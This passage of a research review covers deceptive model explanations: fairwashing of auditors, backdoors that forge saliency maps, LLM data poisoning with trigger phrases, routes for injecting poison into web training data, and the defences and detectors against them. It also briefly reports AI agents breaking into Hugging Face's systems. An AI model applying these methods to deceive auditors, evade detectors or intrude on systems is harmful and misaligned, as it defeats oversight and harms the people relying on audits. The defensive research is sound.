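In the cases so far, the client is the victim, but in fairwashing the adversary is the model's owner, who deceives an auditor. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term for creating the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. It describes a hypothetical company that fears an audit and shows the auditor a simpler, fairer model as an explanation of the one it uses.

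Their algorithm searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) · (disagreement with the real model) + β · unfairness + λK

where K is the number of rules, λ penalises long lists and β sets how much fairness counts. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. From many candidate lists, the company picks one that is at least twice as fair as the real model and agrees with it as often as possible.

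On census data, the real model predicted high income for men and women at rates 13 percentage points apart. The chosen list cut this gap to 5.8 points and agreed with the model on 90.8 per cent of people. An auditing tool ranked being male as the second most important feature in the real model and the least important in the list. On data about reoffending, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 to 8 points, but the list disagreed with the real model in a quarter of cases, which makes it a poor explanation. Explaining one decision at a time was easier. For each rejected woman in the census experiment, the algorithm found a list that also rejected her but showed no unfairness among the people most similar to her.

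The company can do this just by querying its own model, without changing how it trains the model. Poisoned training is therefore only one way to reach the goal of fairwashing.

Research from 2026 focuses more on explanations that are true but selective. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if a better one exists under the lender's own ranking rule. In one of their examples, a model rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job who earns €25,000. It would accept a man who earns €28,000, or a woman of 31 with a permanent job who earns €26,000. A rule that favours the fewest changes ranks the man first, which reveals the role of sex. But the lender can look at the possible explanations and then announce that it ranks them by distance on rescaled features. The woman's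 distance is 1.025 and the man's is 1.044, so the explanation that hides the role of sex now comes first. Hinns and colleagues found such choices very hard to detect, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and call fairwashing a structural risk of all explanations computed after training. They argue that an auditor cannot tell from records of a model's behaviour whether it reasons fairly without also making assumptions about cause and effect. This argument is convincing when the auditor sees only what the lender chooses to release. It is weaker when the auditor can run an experiment by submitting applications that differ only in sex, though even then the auditor could miss discrimination through features that stand in for sex.

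The owner can do at least as much as a training-process adversary, and usually more, because it keeps control of the model. Its best way to deceive the auditor depends on what the auditor receives.

| What the auditor receives | The lender's easiest deception | Must it change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation from the lender | Explain a fairer substitute, or pick a convenient explanation | No |
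| Answers to her queries | Change some answers during the audit | No |
| The model and a sample chosen by the lender | Skew the sample | No |
| The model, which she tests on her own records | Train the model so that sex appears unimportant | Yes |

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) simulates the deception in the second row with a provider that alters enough outputs to hide half of its unfairness. For the third row, *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) uses disparate impact, the rate of favourable predictions for women divided by the rate for men, where 1 means equal rates. Raising the average capital gain in the test data moved the ratio closer to 1 without changing the model, presumably because large gains lead the model to predict a high income for either sex.

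Only the last row requires interference with the model. It includes Dimanov and colleagues' penalty on the sensitive column and Slack and colleagues' attack. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats Slack and colleagues' attack to test whether a quality score for explanations can expose it, so researchers still use the attack as a test case about six years later. A lender doesn't need a trigger for either attack, and one would be of little use because the auditor chooses the records.

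The lender also tends to know more than an outside supplier. It knows which feature it must hide and may negotiate the terms of the audit, including the explanation method. If the auditor must query the model through the lender's service, the lender can recognise the method while it is running. LIME, for example, submits many slightly altered copies of one record, which few ordinary customers do. *XposedMIA* assumes a service that limits queries per user and filters out sequences of closely related ones, so the tools for recognising or blocking such an audit could look like normal security. It is therefore unrealistic to assume that an owner who answers the auditor's queries does not know the explanation method at inference time. That assumption becomes plausible only once the auditor has her own copy of the model.

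Goethals and colleagues name three motives for manipulating explanations: avoiding liability, promoting one's beliefs and making more money. The lender has the first and third, because it wants to keep making the same profitable decisions without being held liable for them. Its motive is clearer than that of the X-ray supplier, who gains only if an unmanipulated map would have lost it the contract, and it already has all the access it needs. But the lender doesn't need to poison anything as long as the auditor accepts the lender's explanations, answers or sample.

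## What the client can check

A threat model also includes assumptions about the defender. Most papers on forged explanations assume a client who measures accuracy on clean data and looks at some explanations. Further checks can stop some of the attacks, but each requires more from the supplier or more work from the client. The table lists the options for a hospital that wants to check its X-ray classifier.

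| Check | What the hospital needs | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the explanation method after delivery | The weights, or query access for black-box methods | A forgery prepared for the chosen method |
| Comparing several methods | The same | A forgery prepared for all of them |
| Fine-tuning | The weights and trusted scans | Behaviour that the trusted scans don't touch |
| Searching for a backdoor | The weights and clean scans, sometimes the training data | Triggers that leave the diagnosis alone |
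| Comparing with a reference model | A second classifier for the same task | Changes no larger than honest models' differences |
| Retraining | The training data, its own code and full computing costs | Poisoned data |
| Proof of training | The supplier's records and data, and part of the computing costs | Poisoned data and poisoned starting weights |

### One method chosen late, or several at once

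The hospital can draw an explanation method at random after delivery with almost no effort, and Noppel's transfer experiment suggests that it helps if the methods on the list work differently from one another. However, a single draw gives the radiologist only one map from which to recognise that something is wrong.

The client can run several explanation methods on every scan and compare the results. Noppel discusses a client who accepts an explanation only if the methods agree, and mentions earlier work that averages their maps. If one of three maps hides the trigger and the other two highlight it, the trigger's average score is still two thirds of its usual value. An adversary who forges all three maps, as in the joint attacks, defeats both schemes.

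The greater difficulty is that explanation methods disagree even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* shows four explanations of an untampered neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. Gradient saliency ranked a score for family history first, while SHAP ranked glucose first. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, but LIME and Integrated Gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes.

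Suppose one classifier in a hundred is manipulated, and two methods disagree strongly on 40 per cent of scans for an unmanipulated classifier and 90 per cent for a manipulated one. A strong disagreement on one scan then raises the probability of manipulation from 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent.

A disagreement is more informative between explanation methods that normally agree, but such methods are usually closely related, so one attack is likely to manipulate them all. Methods from different families disagree more often even without an attack. The hospital can partly correct for this by measuring how much two methods usually differ on its own scans. Trigger-based attacks are designed to leave the maps of ordinary scans unchanged, so an unusually large difference on one scan would be a reason to examine it more closely.

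### Fine-tuning on trusted data

The hospital can continue training the classifier on scans it trusts, but this would remove the manipulation only by chance. Ordinary training changes the weights only to improve the diagnoses of those scans. None of them contains the trigger, so the loss is the same whether or not the manipulation remains.

Backdoors in language models often survive further training. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) cites three studies in which pretrained models kept their backdoors after users fine-tuned them. In the experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues, further training on clean data barely reduced the planted behaviour. A forged saliency map may be more fragile than a forged prediction, because small changes to the weights can alter a gradient without altering the predicted class. A limited search found no measurements of this difference.

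### Searching for a backdoor

In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska tested four standard backdoor defences against their prediction-preserving attack and concluded that none was effective. They say most existing defences fail because they expect the trigger to change the predicted class, and this trigger changes only the saliency map.

Neural Cleanse depends most directly on triggers that force the model to predict a particular class. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class. A class that needs a far smaller pattern than the others probably has a trigger. The method measures this difference with an anomaly index and raises an alarm above 2. None of the attacked networks scored above 2. This result does not extend to dual and explanation-preserving attacks, because their triggers do force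 a class, which Neural Cleanse could detect.

Activation clustering checks whether the values in the network's last hidden layer form two groups. In an ordinary backdoor, a triggered scan and a real pneumonia scan get the same label for different reasons, so their values tend to form separate clusters. If the trigger leaves the diagnosis unchanged, the values are less likely to separate. The method normally requires the poisoned training set, which the buyer of a finished model rarely has. Fang and Choromanska instead used 320 pairs of clean and triggered images, which is more than a hospital could expect to have. In most cases the method could hardly separate the clean images from the triggered ones, but it succeeded in some, so "ineffective" is slightly too strong.

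Fine-pruning removes the neurons with the smallest activations, on the theory that a backdoor uses neurons that ordinary images leave idle. If it works, the attack should disappear before accuracy drops. For the targeted attacks, forged maps remained common at pruning levels that left accuracy largely intact. For some untargeted attacks, pruning increased the success rate. The forged maps probably don't depend on a few idle neurons, since the explanation method uses much of the network.

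Denoising is meant to destroy the trigger by smoothing each image before classification. It could not remove the photo filter from the bird pictures, but it disturbed the moiré stripes on the X-rays. The researchers smoothed the scans as strongly as they could while keeping the AUROC at 0.80 or higher.

| Attack on the X-ray network | Success before (%) | Success after denoising (%) | AUROC on clean scans, before → after |
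|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, targeted | 83.7 | 17.5 | 0.837 → 0.819 |
| Grad-CAM, untargeted | 88.0 | 53.8 | 0.828 → 0.810 |
| SimpleGrad, targeted | 75.0 | 19.6 | 0.822 → 0.809 |
| SimpleGrad, untargeted | 63.1 | 27.1 | 0.831 → 0.814 |
| VisualBackProp, targeted | 94.0 | 15.7 | 0.836 → 0.817 |
| VisualBackProp, untargeted | 99.2 | 73.7 | 0.836 → 0.810 |

Fang and Choromanska count denoising, which smooths the scans, as a failure because the attack survives in part. A hospital might disagree, since denoising cut the success of all three targeted attacks to below 20 per cent and reduced the AUROC by less than 0.02. But the hospital would have to smooth every scan without knowing whether it contained a trigger, and an adversary who expected this could choose a trigger that survives smoothing.

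Noppel tried adding random noise to the input, but this was useless against his dual attack, which uses a black-and-white square as its trigger. The classifier's accuracy on clean images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, while the trigger kept working until the noise reached 2.5. SmoothGrad helped only slightly, and only against an adversary who had not prepared for it, and it required about 50 times as much computation.

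### Defences that trust the explanation

Some defences use saliency maps to find triggers, so anyone who can forge the map can also disable the defence. Noppel showed this on two such defences with his explanation-preserving attack.

SentiNet cuts out the region that the map highlights, pastes it onto clean images and counts how often the prediction changes. A trigger changes nearly all the predictions, while a piece of an ordinary object changes few. As a control, SentiNet also pastes a meaningless pattern over the same region and records the classifier's confidence. Noppel trained a second classifier on these two measurements to tell triggered images from clean ones. This second classifier was almost perfect for an ordinary backdoor, but at most 65 per cent accurate for the disguised one, where guessing would give 50 per cent, because SentiNet had cut out the wrong region and missed the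 trigger.

Februus erases the highlighted region of every image, without trying to detect a trigger, and fills the gap with generated content. Training the generator requires a clean dataset. Februus cut the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100 to 6.3 per cent, but the disguised backdoor succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time both before and after. The hospital would lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy with either backdoor.

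Das and colleagues apply the same idea to text classifiers. They score each word by multiplying the amount by which its attention exceeds the average by the ratio of its gradient's size to the average. Suppose the trigger receives 4 units of attention where the average is 1, and has three times the average gradient. Its score is (4 − 1) × 3 = 9. An ordinary word with 1.5 units and 1.2 times the average gradient scores 0.6. If the highest score in a text exceeds a threshold set on clean texts, the defence misspells the suspicious word, which usually stops it from working as a trigger.

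The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of clean texts. Das and colleagues report that the method reduced attack success more than existing defences did, on three language models and against three kinds of backdoor. All three kinds were designed to change predictions, not attributions. An adversary who trained the model to keep the trigger's gradient at half the average would cut the trigger's score from 9 to 1.5, which might escape detection. Published attacks on gradient saliency suggest that such training is feasible, at least for images and tabular data.

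These defences are still somewhat useful if the adversary did not expect them. A hospital could run SentiNet with a different explanation method from the one its designers chose, which might reveal a trigger hidden from the usual method.

### Comparing with a reference model

If an intruder has altered a model and the hospital still has the original file, the hospital can detect the change by comparing the two files, without examining any maps. A reference model is useful for checking explanations when no original is available and the hospital has to train its own classifier or buy one elsewhere.

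Comparing the supplier's model with a reference model can reveal a dual or explanation-preserving attack without using explanations, because the reference model should classify the triggered scan as "healthy" when the supplier's model classifies it as "pneumonia". But unpoisoned classifiers with the same accuracy can still disagree on many scans, so the triggered scan may be just one of many disagreements.

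To detect a prediction-preserving attack, the hospital has to compare explanation maps. Even on inputs without a trigger, the explanations from Noppel's manipulated models differed from those of the original models. In the joint version of this attack, the Relevance-CAM maps of clean images had a correlation of only about 0.66 with the original maps, although the Grad-CAM maps stayed at about 0.97. In the malware experiment, the lists of the ten most important features for ordinary apps overlapped by 88 per cent. These figures compare each manipulated model with the model the adversary started from. An independently trained network would give different explanations even if nobody had manipulated it.

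One way to measure such innocent variation is to train many reference models. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes work by Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, who used 35 convolutional networks to look for manipulated Grad-CAM maps. Their first detector learned from maps labelled as honest or manipulated, which a hospital would rarely have. Their second needed no labels and checked whether the parts highlighted in a map reproduced the model's prediction as well as they did for the reference networks. They concluded that detection is difficult without knowledge of the subject, and especially so when manipulation is occasional, as it would be with a trigger that appears on one scan in a thousand.

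### Retraining and proof of training

The hospital can retrain the classifier from scratch with its own code and the ordinary loss, which removes any loss term that targeted the explanations and any edits to the weights. False labels in the data could still plant a backdoor, but the model would not have been trained to keep it out of the explanation map.

Retraining does not protect against a data-only adversary, whose poisons are designed to work when the victim trains the model. The counterfactual attack by Artelt and colleagues would still succeed. The hospital also has to start from weights it trusts, because a manipulated pretrained network could bring the forgery back. Retraining does let the hospital add its own protections, such as the adversarial training that Noppel proposes. This method trains the model on perturbed inputs to make its explanations harder to change at inference,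 but it isn't designed to stop triggers planted in training.

A hospital that can retrain the classifier itself needs the supplier for little except collecting the data. Proof of training is meant to take less computation than full retraining. The supplier saves the weights at regular intervals and records which scans it used in each interval, in which order and with which loss. The hospital picks some intervals, repeats the training from one saved set of weights to the next, and checks that it gets nearly the same result. If 5 per cent of 1,000 intervals used a forbidden loss, repeating 60 randomly chosen intervals would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

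The attacks with an explanation term fine-tune a finished model, for only five passes through the data in the malware experiment. The manipulation could therefore fit into the last few training intervals, which a random sample may miss. The hospital should always repeat these intervals and check that they produce the delivered weights.

The results also won't match exactly, because different graphics cards round numbers differently, so the hospital has to tolerate small deviations. An adversary could try to hide a manipulation in many small steps, each within the tolerance. The records show how the supplier trained the model, but they don't show whether the data had been tampered with. The limited search found no tests of retraining or proof of training against forged explanations, so the case for both rests on what the attacks require.

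### Testing explanations of tabular models

An auditor without access to the model's weights can still test for Slack and colleagues' attack, in which a model uses race to decide on real records but a harmless feature to decide on the altered copies that LIME or SHAP submits. Carmichael and Scheirer look for this change in behaviour. The auditor needs only the model's final decisions and a set of realistic records that she collects herself.

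For each altered copy, their method finds the most similar real records and checks whether the model treats the copy as it treats them. The score is

d_other / (d_same + d_other)

where d_same is the typical distance to neighbours that received the same decision as the copy, and d_other is the distance to neighbours that received the opposite one. Suppose the neighbours labelled "high risk" are at a distance of 1 and those labelled "low risk" at a distance of 4. If the model labels the copy "high risk", the score is 4/5 = 0.8. If it labels the copy "low risk", the score is 0.2, which is suspicious. The auditor compares the scores of altered copies with those of real records, and a large excess of low scores among the copies indicates an attack.

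Researchers tested ten attacked and six honest combinations of model and explanation method, on data about reoffending, credit and crime. For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separated the attacked models from the honest ones without error. For LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, because LIME's copies are so unrealistic that even an honest model gives odd outputs for them. The researchers found these ranges after seeing all the results, so an auditor who had to set a LIME threshold beforehand would need luck to choose correctly.

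The auditor can use the same scores to repair the explanation by discarding the suspicious copies, generating new ones and running LIME or SHAP on those that remain. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the rank correlation between LIME's scores and the features used by the model that predicts reoffending. It was 0.31 without an attack, fell to 0.10 under the stronger attack and returned to 0.31 after the repair.

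In their threat model, the adversary does not know which explanation method the auditor uses. But the attacks in their experiments follow Slack and colleagues, who trained the detector on copies from LIME or SHAP specifically. This adversary is stronger than the one in the threat model, so the detection results are more convincing. The auditor's detection method also takes many queries, with results becoming stable at about 1,000 copies per record. The auditor would have to spread these queries out to avoid suspicion, and a provider that used the deception only occasionally might escape detection.

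*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* presents a test called AXE, which uses real records rather than altered copies. AXE checks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's decisions. For each record, it finds the most similar records based on those features alone and predicts the decision that most of them received. A good explanation leads to accurate predictions. AXE needs the model's decisions on a dataset but not its weights, and the model cannot distinguish test inputs from ordinary ones because they are all real.

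On ten models built with Slack and colleagues' attack, AXE gave true explanations, which named the protected feature, scores between 0.96 and 1.00. It gave false ones, which named the adversary's decoy, scores between 0.68 and 0.77. Two older measures, which alter features and track the output, were wrong in half the cases because the attack defeats them the same way it defeats LIME.

These conditions were favourable because the models used a single feature and the researchers wrote the competing explanations themselves. An auditor with one explanation that scores 0.74 has to decide whether it is false or incomplete. AXE also can't distinguish sex from a perfect proxy for sex, because it measures whether a feature predicts the decision, not whether the model uses it.

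AXE would probably also miss the dual attack on the malware detector. The forged explanation lists features of harmless apps. Most apps with those features are harmless, and the detector labels this app harmless too, so AXE would probably rate the explanation highly.

### Whether fairwashing can be detected at all

If a lender explains its model through a simpler surrogate, the auditor can compare the two on the same customers. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) proved that, except in trivial cases, such a surrogate understates the unfairness of an unfair model. They assume that the lender has no reason to offer a surrogate that looks less fair than the model.

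Suppose the model approves 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, a gap Δ of 20 percentage points. Let T be the share of approved customers whom the surrogate also approves, and F the share of rejected customers whom it wrongly approves. If T and F are the same for both sexes, the surrogate understates the gap by

Δ · (1 + F − T)

With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, that comes to 4 points, although nobody intended to deceive. To hide much more, the lender has to make the surrogate's errors differ between men and women.

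| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| T and F for men | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.85 and 0.00 |
| T and F for women | 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.00 and 0.10 |
| Approved, men and women | 50% and 34% | 42.5% and 37% |
| Apparent gap | 16 points | 5.5 points |
| Agreement with the model | 90% | about 93% |

The fairwashed surrogate agrees with the model more often than the honest one does, so an auditor who checked only agreement would prefer the fairwashed one. Shamsabadi and colleagues' detector, FRAUD-Detect, instead measures how much the pattern of errors differs between the groups. The auditor needs the surrogate and the decisions that complaining customers received, but no access to the model itself. In tests on three datasets, the scores of an honest and a fairwashed surrogate could differ by more than 0.6. The score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the patterns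 are identical.

They also tested a lender that knows about the detector and tries to keep the error patterns similar. That lender could no longer bring the apparent gap below 10 percentage points. The theorem shows that fairwashing can't be eliminated, but deliberate fairwashing may still be detectable. The detector doesn't help the hospital, because it relies on prediction errors and a saliency map makes no predictions.

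Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues had been more pessimistic in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021). They found that a fairwashed surrogate also fits customers it was not built to explain, and that a surrogate built for one model can be used for another. Testing the surrogate on new customers is therefore unlikely to expose it. They propose that the auditor find out how fair or unfair a surrogate can look while still agreeing closely with the model. If the apparent gap can be anything from 2 to 18 points, the auditor can learn little about the model from the surrogate the lender chose.

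These tests assume that the auditor sees the lender's real decisions, but a lender that answers the auditor's queries can change its answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing these answers with a second, independent source and counting the inconsistencies. On census data, this method had a 70 per cent chance of detecting a provider that practised positive discrimination during the audit. The chance was 80 per cent when the provider flipped answers at random and 57 per cent when it shifted scores.

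Without a second source, deeper access to the model matters most. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different, similar input. They trained detectors on 1,500 small artificial classifiers and measured how well the detectors separated honest from false replies, again by AUROC. When the detectors received only the predicted class, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the detector. Adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69.

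These experiments concern false answers, not poisoned explanations, and the classifiers had just five inputs. The experiments still give the auditor a reason to ask for a model's internal values, which are harder to fake consistently than a yes-or-no answer. Companies often refuse access to these values to protect trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues describe the external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

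## Evidence that such adversaries exist

Whether a hospital should pay for any of these checks depends on how likely it is to face an adversary who forges explanations. The claim that such adversaries exist could mean that outsiders can get the access they need, that someone has used such access to poison a model, or that someone has poisoned a model specifically to falsify its explanations. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most of the available evidence concerns access.

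### How many poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether poisoning a language model takes a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Researchers used to assume that it does, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

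The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

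The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack.

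Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a possible explanation. They analyse how strong a trigger must be in a very small classifier when the adversary poisons a share π of the training data. Strength is the distance by which the trigger shifts an input, so it roughly measures how visible the trigger is. If the model can only weigh features that were fixed before training, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) as π shrinks. If the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, it can learn to detect the trigger itself, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Poisoning a hundredth as much of the data then requires a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times.

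In their experiments on small image datasets, feature learning also made weaker triggers sufficient. But the theory still predicts that the trigger must get stronger as the share of poisoned data falls, and Souly and colleagues never strengthened theirs. Their trigger phrase may have been conspicuous enough from the start.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the language-model study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues also state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

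Writing gibberish after a particular phrase is also about as simple a behaviour as a model can learn. A false reason has to fit each new case to be believable, and nobody has measured how many documents it would take to teach a model to produce one. The comparison is even less favourable to the adversary for saliency maps, because the one attempt to plant an explanation backdoor through data alone altered every training image.

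### Getting the documents into the data

Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting any document into the training data, rather than the number of documents they need. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer instead of adding more pages.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to poison training data. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and whoever trains on them downloads the images later. If a domain's owner lets it lapse, an adversary can buy it and serve different images at the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could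 have poisoned.

Researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The replacements changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60 per cent of cases, although the researchers could not alter any captions.

The other method exploits Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles on a schedule. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but an adversary who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can make a false edit just before it does. The edit then stays in the snapshot permanently.

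Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and six now follow their recommendation to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, which lets users detect any later change. Three newer datasets were released without such hashes after the paper was public.

Language models mostly learn from stored copies of web pages, so an adversary has to get text onto a page before a crawler copies it, and the text then has to pass the developers' filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of doing this through public comment sections, using a sample of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. This public web archive supplies 97 per cent of the documents in one large open training collection.

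| Step | Share that passes (%) |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4 |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9 |
| The page survives the language and quality filters | 5.5 |
| All three | 0.13 |

An adversary would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to place 250 poisoned documents. About 6,300 of those pages would have a comment section, so the adversary would need to post one comment on each. A program could do that, at least on sites without good spam protection. The estimate doesn't account for spam protection, because Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into archived copies instead of posting them on live sites. It also depends on one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

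The researchers also tested how such comments would affect a model. They wrote short texts that recommended one of two competing brands, and trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which these texts made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens. The largest model preferred the promoted brand in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent without the poison. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

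Each of these texts gave a reason for its recommendation, such as comfort or reliability. Graf and colleagues measured only which brand the model preferred. They could also have tested for poisoned explanations by asking the model to justify its choice and checking whether it repeated the planted reasons.

### How much clients depend on outsiders

The dataset downloads and the share of Common Crawl in training collections show that model builders rely heavily on data they have not checked. They don't show how often organisations buy finished models, the arrangement that best suits an adversary who wants to forge saliency maps. Cinà and colleagues write that outsourced training attracts companies with limited budgets, but give no figures.

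They also cite Kumar and co-authors, who found that companies working with machine learning feared data poisoning more than any other attack on it. The finding is several years old and measures companies' fears, not actual attacks on them. A company could also fear poisoning because it can cause wrong predictions, without having considered its effect on explanations.

Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the web. Judging the threat to explanations would require surveying hospitals, banks and auditors about who trained their models, who computes the explanations and whether anyone acts on them.

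### Poisoning outside the laboratory

People have deliberately fed false material to learning systems. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, and the company shut it down after 16 hours, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts. Cinà and colleagues describe how extremists labelled pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" to manipulate Google's image search. In both cases, the people responsible wanted to produce offensive results that everyone could see, whereas an adversary who poisons explanations needs a model whose behaviour gives no cause for alarm.

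More recent poisoning comes from people who object to companies training AI on their work. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the tools these people use in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. One is Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can direct AI companies' crawlers to it. Three annotators checked 322 of its documents and found mistakes such as invented facts or broken logic in 68 per cent. Other tools, known as tarpits, waste crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless series of meaningless pages.

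The researchers then looked for the output of these tools in Common Crawl. In the first half of 2026, the archive had stored 564 different documents from the addresses that users had disclosed on Reddit. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the rest were filler from two tarpits. Fourteen is far below the 250 used in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, and the documents would not all train a model to do the same thing.

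Filters for training data would not necessarily stop deliberate poison. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through a public set of these filters, 93.6 per cent passed, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code. They also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released training dataset, and found one tarpit page. Their study shows that deliberate poison reaches training data, but not that it has changed a model, because they did not train one on this material.

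Carlini and colleagues had earlier searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different images, which could be a sign that someone was already buying expired domains to poison image datasets. In one dataset of about 3 million images, the only match belonged to a domain speculator showing advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M either. About 183 million of its images had changed since its release, nearly always for ordinary reasons as far as they could tell, but they examined only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved. Their own attack needed only 1,000 images, so a careful adversary could easily have escaped this search.

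Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, while Cinà and colleagues wrote that poisoning already happens in practice. Both statements can be true, because Tay and the image search learned from material that users sent them directly, so nobody had to corrupt a dataset used to train many models.

Reports of malicious models on public hubs need similar care because "malicious" can refer to hostile code or to poisoned weights. Some file formats let a model file run code when somebody opens it, which an attacker can use to steal passwords or take over the computer, whether or not the model itself works. A poisoned model contains no hostile code, but its weights produce behaviour that the user did not ask for. A scanner that looks for hostile code can catch the first kind but not the second, so counts of infected files are not counts of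 poisoned models. Similarly, a break-in at a hub, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, is evidence of model poisoning only if the intruders changed hosted weights or data.

### Falsified explanations

The research cited here documents no case in which somebody poisoned a model to falsify its explanations. However, these studies of real poisoning didn't look for falsified explanations. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched for the output of known tools, and Carlini and colleagues searched for altered images. The published attacks on explanations are experiments that researchers ran on their own models, and the company that deceives its auditor in Aïvodji and colleagues' *Fairwashing* is hypothetical.

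That absence is stronger evidence that no real case has occurred if such a case would be likely to become public. If an auditor starts with a 50 per cent estimate that at least one has occurred, hearing of none should lower it to about 9 per cent if a real case had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public, but only to about 49 per cent if the chance was 5 per cent.

The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Tay's makers learned of the problem within hours because its output offended people. An attack that preserves predictions causes no wrong diagnoses for victims to complain about. For a case to become public, somebody would have to run an explanation method on the right inputs, notice that the result was false, rule out the many innocent causes of odd explanations, and show that a person had intended it. Published work on outsourced training suggests that few clients take even the first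 step for security reasons, since the client it usually describes checks only accuracy.

Intent is especially hard to establish from the model. A lender that penalises its model during training for using sex as a feature, as in the experiment by Dimanov and colleagues, can say that it wanted a fairer model, and this may be true. A regulator or court is better placed than a researcher to determine intent, because it can demand internal documents and question employees. An email about hiding a feature from the auditor would be stronger evidence of intent than any comparison of heatmaps.

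Any cases of fairwashing that a regulator or court has proven would also need to be sorted by method. A bank that gave customers invented reasons would have falsified its explanations without touching the model. Such a case would confirm the motive, but not that anyone had acted on it by poisoning a model's training.

### How realistic a threat model has to be

Security researchers disagree about whether to study powerful adversaries that nobody has yet seen. Carlini and colleagues complained that, across a vast literature, researchers assume an adversary can modify the training data and then ask what harm would follow. Cinà and colleagues made a related objection to one stealthy poisoning attack, which works only if the adversary controls the entire training set.

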